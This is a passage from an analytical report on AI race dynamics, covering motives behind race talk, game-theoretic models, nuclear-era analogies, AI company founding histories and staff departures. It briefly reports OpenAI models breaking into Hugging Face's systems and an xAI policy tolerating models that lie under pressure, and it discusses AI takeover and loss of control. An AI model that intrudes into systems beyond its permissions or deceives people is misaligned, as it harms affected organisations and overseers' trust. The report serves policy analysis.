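If everyone has a motive, we can't settle the question by asking who benefits. A motive does make a person's word weaker evidence. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and a company warns you about it. If the company would be three times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, your estimate should rise to 43%. If it would profit enough to give the warning either way, your estimate should stay at 20%. The company's motive alone is not a reason to go below 20%.

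A speaker's motive matters even less when other people can check the evidence. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems whether or not Anthropic benefits from saying so. Likewise, China's progress in AI is real even though lobbyists exaggerate what it implies about state laws.

Evidence of bad faith has to come from conduct that the stated reason can't explain. A company that says it can't be careful because its rivals won't be should welcome a rule that binds all of them. If it lobbies against such a rule, it probably objects to the burden of being careful. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill would have covered any company that did business in California and developed a sufficiently large model. But OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, and a state law couldn't bind companies operating only in China, so its opposition is only moderate evidence of bad faith.

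Brockman's position is also hard to interpret. He helped fund a network that worked to defeat the author of a safety bill, but in November 2026 he and Altman proposed that companies agree on limits to AI's capabilities. He may have changed his mind, or he may accept limits only if they are national or voluntary.

A federal bill that regulates all the leading companies would be a clearer test of their motives. One draft, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, appeared in June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups objected to it, and one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's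 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A company that objected to the audits but wanted to keep the ban on state laws would show that it was trying to avoid regulation rather than keep up with its main American rivals, since the audits would apply equally to them.

Selective concern about China is another warning sign. Someone who puts beating China ahead of almost everything else should be reluctant to sell it advanced chips. Yet the Trump administration has cited the race as a reason to oppose safety rules while allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Supporters say these sales keep China dependent on American technology. That may be a real reason, but the argument also helps Nvidia, which profits from the sales.

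A company that wants a slowdown is less likely to be acting out of self-interest if it supports rules that burden it more than its smaller rivals. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it endorsed California's SB 53, whose strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That endorsement is hard to explain as an attempt to keep out start-ups. The charge of self-interest is stronger on China, because Anthropic supports chip controls that hold back its foreign competitors and place very little burden on Anthropic itself.

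### How a belief can start a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were among the first to study in detail whether race talk helps cause a race. Their 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separates the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety and governance, or a greater chance of conflict. Race talk makes decisions seem urgent and suggests that only one side can win, which leaves little room for slow discussion among everyone affected. It can also provoke a real race. They thought the talk had some basis, because companies were already competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they thought researchers could help by describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

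In 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world", which is now the most famous line in race talk. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) describes how that view became common in national capitals, and warns that describing AI competition as an arms race creates new risks. People who quote Putin usually leave out that he also said nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led.

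A race can start this way even if nobody lies or behaves irrationally. In the stag hunt at the start of this report, a player should be careful if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will be. Suppose a government is 80% confident, and its advisers then warn that the rival is racing. They would give this warning 90% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it weren't. The warning should lower the government's confidence to

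(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 64%,

which is just under two-thirds. The government speeds up, although its rival is still more likely than not to be careful. The rival sees this and speeds up too, and the advisers can then point to a real race as proof that they were right.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race whatever they believe about each other, so talk can't cause the race. The charge that race talk helps cause a race is therefore most plausible if AI development is a stag hunt, in which each side races only if it expects the other to.

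Arbel and Tokson think that race policies can create a security dilemma in AI. They also think that talk of a race both puts real pressure on companies to hurry and gives companies that neglect safety "a convenient alibi".

### Experiments and polls

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) tested whether the name of a game changes how people play it. They had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma under one of two names, with identical payoffs. In the first round, about two-thirds cooperated when the researchers called it the Community Game, compared with about a third when they called it the Wall Street Game.

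Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) tested why a game's name affects how people play it. They compared a "Community Game" with a "Stock Market Game" and found that the name stopped mattering when the second player could see what the first had done. The name therefore seems to work mainly by changing what players expect from each other, which is how race talk would have to work. The result also suggests that countries could protect themselves from misleading talk by letting each other see what they are doing. But the players were students with small stakes, and a government knows much more about its rival than the name of a game.

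Polls give less reason to think race talk persuades the public to reject regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. A 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 75% of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to be first. The poll described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, so it probably exaggerated support for caution.

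Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found in a 2018 survey that Americans tended to agree both that their country should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. Evidently many people can believe in a race without giving up on cooperation. But none of these polls measures how much race talk changes opinions. To measure that, researchers could tell a random half of their respondents about a race with China and then ask everyone about the same safety law. Even then, officials' views would probably matter more than the public's.

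### The German bomb and the missile gap

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable because scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

German officials decided in 1942 not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale. Their scientists continued a small research programme and never got a reactor to work. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. In late 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The American project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it on grounds of conscience when the original reason for it, fear of a German bomb, disappeared.

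America's belief helped cause a race with the Soviet Union, though not with Germany, because the Germans didn't know how large the American effort was. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies later obtained many of the details. The Soviet Union might well have built a bomb anyway, though probably not as early as 1949.

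The "missile gap" better fits the charge that race talk serves its users. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. The air force, which would operate many of America's own missiles, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy used the gap to attack the government in his presidential campaign. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

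By September 1961, satellite photographs had reduced the American estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four long-range missiles ready to fire and the United States had several dozen, so the gap was in America's favour.

Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1967 speech Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal. He thought the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one. By 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The false belief clearly made the race bigger, though the Soviet leaders' humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis was also a cause.

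Such a belief can be corrected, but the correction can come late. Kennedy's officials learned from the satellites that the belief was wrong before most of the Minuteman missiles were built, but by then Congress and the air force expected a large number of them.

### Companies founded out of distrust

People who worried about AI safety may have helped to start a race among companies in a similar way. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", and he and Musk announced OpenAI that December. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". These emails became public because Musk later sued OpenAI.

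The founders soon distrusted each other as well. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" by DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and told him they worried that he wanted that kind of control himself. Musk left the board the next year. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a race without time for safety, and promised that if a careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

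Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. In his November essay, Amodei writes that they thought a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry by starting a "race to the top". He denies that they planned to build a safe AI before someone else built a dangerous one. But in the same essay he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which sounds like a reason to race. In 2023 Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 could be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

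The pattern continued when Musk founded xAI in 2023, within months of signing an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. Each founder could say that AI was coming anyway and that the existing companies weren't trustworthy enough. Each new company gave the next founder a stronger reason to believe the same thing, and gave the existing companies another rival. In most of the models, adding a rival makes the race more dangerous.

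Defenders of these companies reply that the companies have improved the industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks soon after Anthropic did, and OpenAI has now brought in outside evaluators too. The defenders also argue that someone else would have built the technology, which is probably true, since Google already had a capable chatbot.

Google offered the public a chatbot only after ChatGPT came out, and in April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to move faster. OpenAI, which was founded because of fear of Google's lead, had pushed Google to speed up. So OpenAI may not have affected whether language models arrived, but it almost certainly affected when the public got them and how hard companies competed over them.

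Anthropic had a chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later. This supports the belief of Anthropic's founders that if they held back, somebody else would go ahead, but safety-minded people had also founded OpenAI for that reason.

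## Does a race justify a careful developer in going faster?

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic distrusted the companies that already led the field, and each group decided to build the technology itself. Governments can reason the same way about a foreign rival. But a developer that joins a race also changes it, so anyone defending the decision to join has to show that the change would be for the better, not just that others are already racing.

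### The case for speed

The best-known argument for racing is *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expects superintelligence to do decades of military research in a few years. He points to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He also thinks a dictator with superintelligence could rule through obedient robot police, without fear of a coup.

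Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously, and thinks the United States needs a lead to have time for caution. With a two-year lead, it could stop for, say, six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its AI was safe, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". Once rivals saw that they had lost, he thinks, the United States could offer to share the benefits and leave them alone if they accepted limits on dangerous AI.

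Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed a similar "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in AI and shares the benefits with countries that support it. He also argues that a careful company at the frontier can show that a safety practice is compatible with commercial success, which an outsider can't do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called it a "no-brainer" for companies to take voluntary safety measures and encourage others to follow, though he thought governments would have to act too.

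*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but acknowledges another point in its favour, which is that safety researchers may need very capable models, both to study and to use as assistants. If so, slowing AI development now would also slow safety research, and it would be better to hurry now and slow down later.

### How lost time cancels the benefit of a safer winner

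For this reasoning to work, several things have to be true:

- The developer's extra effort changes who wins.
- The developer really spends its lead on safety.
- Its AI is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than its rival's, or the world would be much better off with it as the winner.
- Its speed doesn't make its rivals go faster.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the last of these. Suppose that a careful developer has a 40% chance of finishing first if it holds back and a 60% chance if it races. Its AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 20%, and its rival's with probability 30%. The overall risk is then:

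- If it holds back: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30% = 26%
- If it races: 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30% = 24%

Racing makes the world safer by two percentage points if nothing else changes. But suppose it also makes both developers finish earlier, and that every two years of safety research would halve the risk from either one. Losing t months then multiplies the risk by 2^(t/24), and the benefit of racing disappears when

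24% × 2^(t/24) = 26%, so t = 2.8 months.

If both developers finish three months earlier than they otherwise would, the careful developer has made a catastrophe more likely by racing, even though it is more likely to win. Other assumptions give different limits:

| Careful developer's risk | Rival's risk | Careful developer's chance of winning, up from 40% | Lost time that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
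| 20% | 30% | 60% | 2.8 months |
| 20% | 30% | 45% | 0.7 months |
| 5% | 30% | 60% | 10.0 months |
| 5% | 30% | 45% | 2.2 months |

If a developer is only somewhat safer than its rival, or if racing barely improves its chances of winning, racing is justified only when it loses the developer less than three months. A developer that is six times as safe as its rival and greatly improves its chances by racing can lose most of a year and still be justified.

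In these figures, all safe outcomes count as equally good, which Aschenbrenner would reject. Suppose a safe victory for the rival is worth half as much as one for the careful developer, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Racing is then worthwhile in the first row unless it means losing more than 14 months. So the case for racing depends more on the belief that the rival would use its power badly than on the belief that its AI would be less safe. But the rival may believe the same about the careful developer, and will then have an equally strong reason to race.

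Racing almost certainly leaves less time for safety work. A developer that races and wins finishes sooner than it would have otherwise, even if no rival reacts. Rivals often do react, as Google did to ChatGPT.

### Can anyone spend a lead?

China now seems to be three to seven months behind, which is closer to the two-month lead that Aschenbrenner thought would leave no room for safety than to the two-year lead he wanted. A six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead.

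The US lead over China also doesn't belong to any one company. In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that Western companies would have to coordinate to use it to pause, because a company that stopped alone for six months would lose its place to an American rival. He wasn't sure that companies would keep their safety promises, and he didn't want private chief executives to control something so powerful. He expected the government to take over AI development by 2027 or 2028. So his argument gives little support to a private company that wants to race.

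Even a government with a large lead might not use it to slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines officials with ambiguous safety test results deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they learn that China has stolen their model and is racing ahead with it. They would be most tempted to carry on when caution mattered most. Similarly, no team in *Intelligence Rising* delayed deploying its most advanced AI over imminent safety concerns.

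Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is useful only if the developer can stop. A test that shows a model is dangerous achieves little if the developer has to release the model anyway. Racing also gives researchers less time to study each model before a more capable one replaces it.

A later pause can make up for this lost time if the later months are useful enough. Suppose racing shortens the path to superintelligence from 36 months to 24 and gives the developer a six-month lead, which it spends entirely on safety. It has lost twelve months and got six back, so it comes out ahead only if each month of the pause is more than twice as useful as each month it lost. That is possible, because researchers would be working with much better models. But nobody has measured how much more useful those months would be, and the calculation assumes that the developer keeps its promise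 to pause.

A developer can also increase its lead without going faster, by making its methods harder to steal. Aschenbrenner himself thought American companies' security was so poor that China could steal their most important methods. If better security keeps a rival six months further behind, the leader gains six months that it could spend on safety. People who want a lead for the sake of safety should therefore put security well ahead of speed.

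### Why a decisive prize makes racing more dangerous

Katzke and Futerman think a race for a decisive advantage risks war, and that risk also makes it harder to build up a lead. A country that was behind could erase the lead by stealing the leader's research. If it couldn't steal the research, it might attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project was finished.

They see three ways the US could avoid provoking an attack. China might not have realised how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no need to race against it. The US might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare any time for safety. If they are right, any lead that gave the US time to work on safety would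 also be large enough to provoke a war.

This is a good reason to doubt that a country could build up a two-year lead in peace. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives to strike first to be "tremendous". But a strong motive for war doesn't always lead to one. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built its own, but the government didn't. Attacking a country that already has nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous. However, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two countries could therefore go to war, each believing it was likely to win.

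Katzke and Futerman also think that a decisive advantage would make it harder to keep control of the AI. A country could gain such an advantage only through very sudden progress, because rivals would keep up if progress were gradual. Sudden progress would leave the least time to develop and test ways of controlling the AI.

Their last objection is that an American victory might not be a victory for democracy. If a superintelligence could defeat any foreign army, the few people in charge of it could probably also overthrow their own government. A race makes this more likely, because it encourages a country to develop the AI quickly and in secret. Aschenbrenner shares this worry about private companies, but trusts the government's chain of command, courts and constitution to prevent a takeover, although they have never had to restrain anyone with that much power.

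### What if the advantage isn't decisive?

A country might win the race and still not be able to dominate its rivals. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, where Katzke also works, separates four claims that people often combine: that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the US to have one, that the US could get one soon, and that trying to get one would still be the best option for the US given how other countries would react. Someone could accept the first three and reject the fourth. The US might also finish ahead of China and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

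Mateusz gives examples of the limits of superior technology. The US failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being much more powerful than its opponents. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have used Stone Age weapons to resist all attempts at contact. The island is a weak example, as Mateusz partly concedes, because the outside world has little to gain by conquering it. But an advantage that would win a war, though with terrible losses, wouldn't let a country settle the world's future on its own terms. It might instead produce something like the Cold War, with both sides better armed.

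Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country would need a large lead in AI to gain a decisive advantage. If AI improves through a series of levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Rivals can also narrow a lead by stealing or copying models, or by sabotaging the leader's data centres. A very rapid intelligence explosion might create a large enough lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human stayed in control.

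They also list five kinds of catastrophe that AI might cause: a takeover by AI that doesn't share human goals, misuse by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Technical safety research mainly addresses the first. If each had an independent 5% chance, the total risk would be 23%, and eliminating the first would only lower it to 19%. Controllable AI might help with the others, but treaties, laws and institutions would still take time to develop, and a race leaves little time for that.

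### Would holding back change what a rival does?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to summarise their argument. In one, each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, the racer gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in this table racing is never worse than holding back, since the result is the same if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

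How much less likely? Let r be the probability that the rival races if you race, and h the probability that it races if you hold back. You can expect 3 − 2r by racing and 3 − 3h by holding back, so holding back is better if

h < 2r/3.

If racing would make the rival certain to race too, restraint is the better choice only if it lowers the chance that the rival races below 67%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact payoffs, so 67% isn't a real estimate. But the calculation shows that their case depends on how rivals respond, which we can't infer from the payoffs alone.

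Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give some evidence that a rival might respond to what a developer does. They note that in 2025 governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and developers gave away many leading models. They took this to mean that no race to AGI had begun and that racing could start one. This is still a reasonable view of the Chinese government, but it no longer describes the leading American companies, whose staff say they are racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that will race whatever happens.

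Defenders of racing can use this gap. Katzke and Futerman describe a situation in which a government that cares only about survival would build superintelligence. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own AI if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it holds back, which it considers just as bad. Two changes could reverse the decision. An agreement with good inspections might lower the 20% to below 10%. Or the government might realise that building carries other risks, such as an independent 15% chance of starting a great-power war, which would raise the total risk of building to 23.5%, above the 20% risk of holding back.

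Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement is "fanciful". Cold War treaties left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that broke a treaty could win everything. This is his best reply, and any treaty would therefore need inspections. But it would then also be very dangerous to use a few months of a lead for safety work. A country six months ahead couldn't safely rely on either a treaty or its lead, though a treaty would at least slow its rival too.

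A country can also restrain a rival without its agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed that countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deserves study but could fail. Better algorithms would eventually let developers do without huge data centres, and if cyberattacks stopped working, the threat would depend on missiles. Deterrence might give countries more time, but it is a poor long-term substitute for an agreement.

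Max Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* rejects the whole entente strategy as "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests". It describes the contest as a "suicide race", in which everyone loses badly if anyone finishes. That is true if nobody can control superintelligence, because then it makes no difference who wins. If some developers could control it and others couldn't, it would still matter who won. The dispute is therefore partly about how hard superintelligence is to control, and neither side can settle it with game theory.

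### The race to the top

Careful companies can also argue that staying at the frontier lets them lead others to copy their safety practices, even if they don't win the race. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy and that within a few months the others "all followed suit". He added that Anthropic sometimes follows the others.

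The dates fit his account fairly well. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were also asking for such policies. Britain requested them from leading companies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. Anthropic's example probably helped, since it showed that a leading company could accept such a policy, but we can't tell how much of the spread it caused. ARC Evals, an outside research group that later became METR, also helped develop the idea, so outsiders can invent good practices, although they need a company willing to try them first.

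Some of the copies were less strict. In its 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that it might adopt some measures only if others adopted similar ones. xAI's policy from the same year included a test of whether its models lie under pressure, and accepted a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. If companies were reliably copying each other's best practices, the leaders should have scored much closer to 52%. The study graded written policies, and a company's actual practices might be better or worse.

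Companies can also weaken their safety commitments in response to each other. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its competitors might carry on. Practices that take little time, such as publishing a policy or admitting outside evaluators, seem to spread more easily than those that slow a company down. We would expect this if the racing argument is right, because a company can adopt the quicker practices without falling behind.

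Voluntary practices can still make laws easier to pass. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and legislators could more easily demand this because leading companies had already done it. This is probably the best evidence for the race to the top, but it doesn't justify going as fast as possible. A company may need to be near the frontier for others to copy it, but it doesn't need to be first, and each month by which it advances the frontier counts against any good its example does.

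### Should safety-minded staff leave?

Employees face the same choice on a smaller scale. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He told them it was time to leave the frontier companies if they truly put safety first. He thinks safety teams aren't doing enough to slow the race, because their work sometimes conflicts with their company's main goal of releasing the next model.

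Bengio rejects the argument that America must build advanced AI before China does. He also rejects each American company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally. At most one company can be the most careful, so if several race because each thinks it is the most careful, most of them are mistaken. Bengio argues that none of them is ready to build advanced AI safely.

Bengio has an interest in the matter because he wants people to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop safe AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. But he also recognises good reasons to stay, especially that employees have far more information and resources than the public.

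Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". Others who shared these worries stayed, including the Anthropic staff who, as Nolan reported, publicly supported Coxon's warning. Coxon, quoted by Bengio, described a less hopeful reason for staying: people had accepted that "the whole race is happening" and tried to make their own work as safe as they could.

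Whether leaving a company helps depends on the researcher's job. A researcher who makes models more capable speeds up the race by staying, and a company that loses many such people will slow down. The effect of a safety researcher leaving is harder to predict. The company might release the same model with fewer checks. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, and such tests need people to design and run them. But good safety work can also make a model easier to sell, and well-known safety researchers make a company look more trustworthy than it may be.

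If the most worried employees quit only the most careful company, they would help its less careful rivals, so Bengio's advice works best if people leave all the companies. Outside evaluators also need knowledgeable people inside the companies to give them access and explain what they find. These are good reasons for some safety staff to stay, but they are also convenient for people with interesting, well-paid jobs. Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. An employee who stays to influence a company should be able to name a decision they changed, and should decide in advance what would be a good enough reason to leave.
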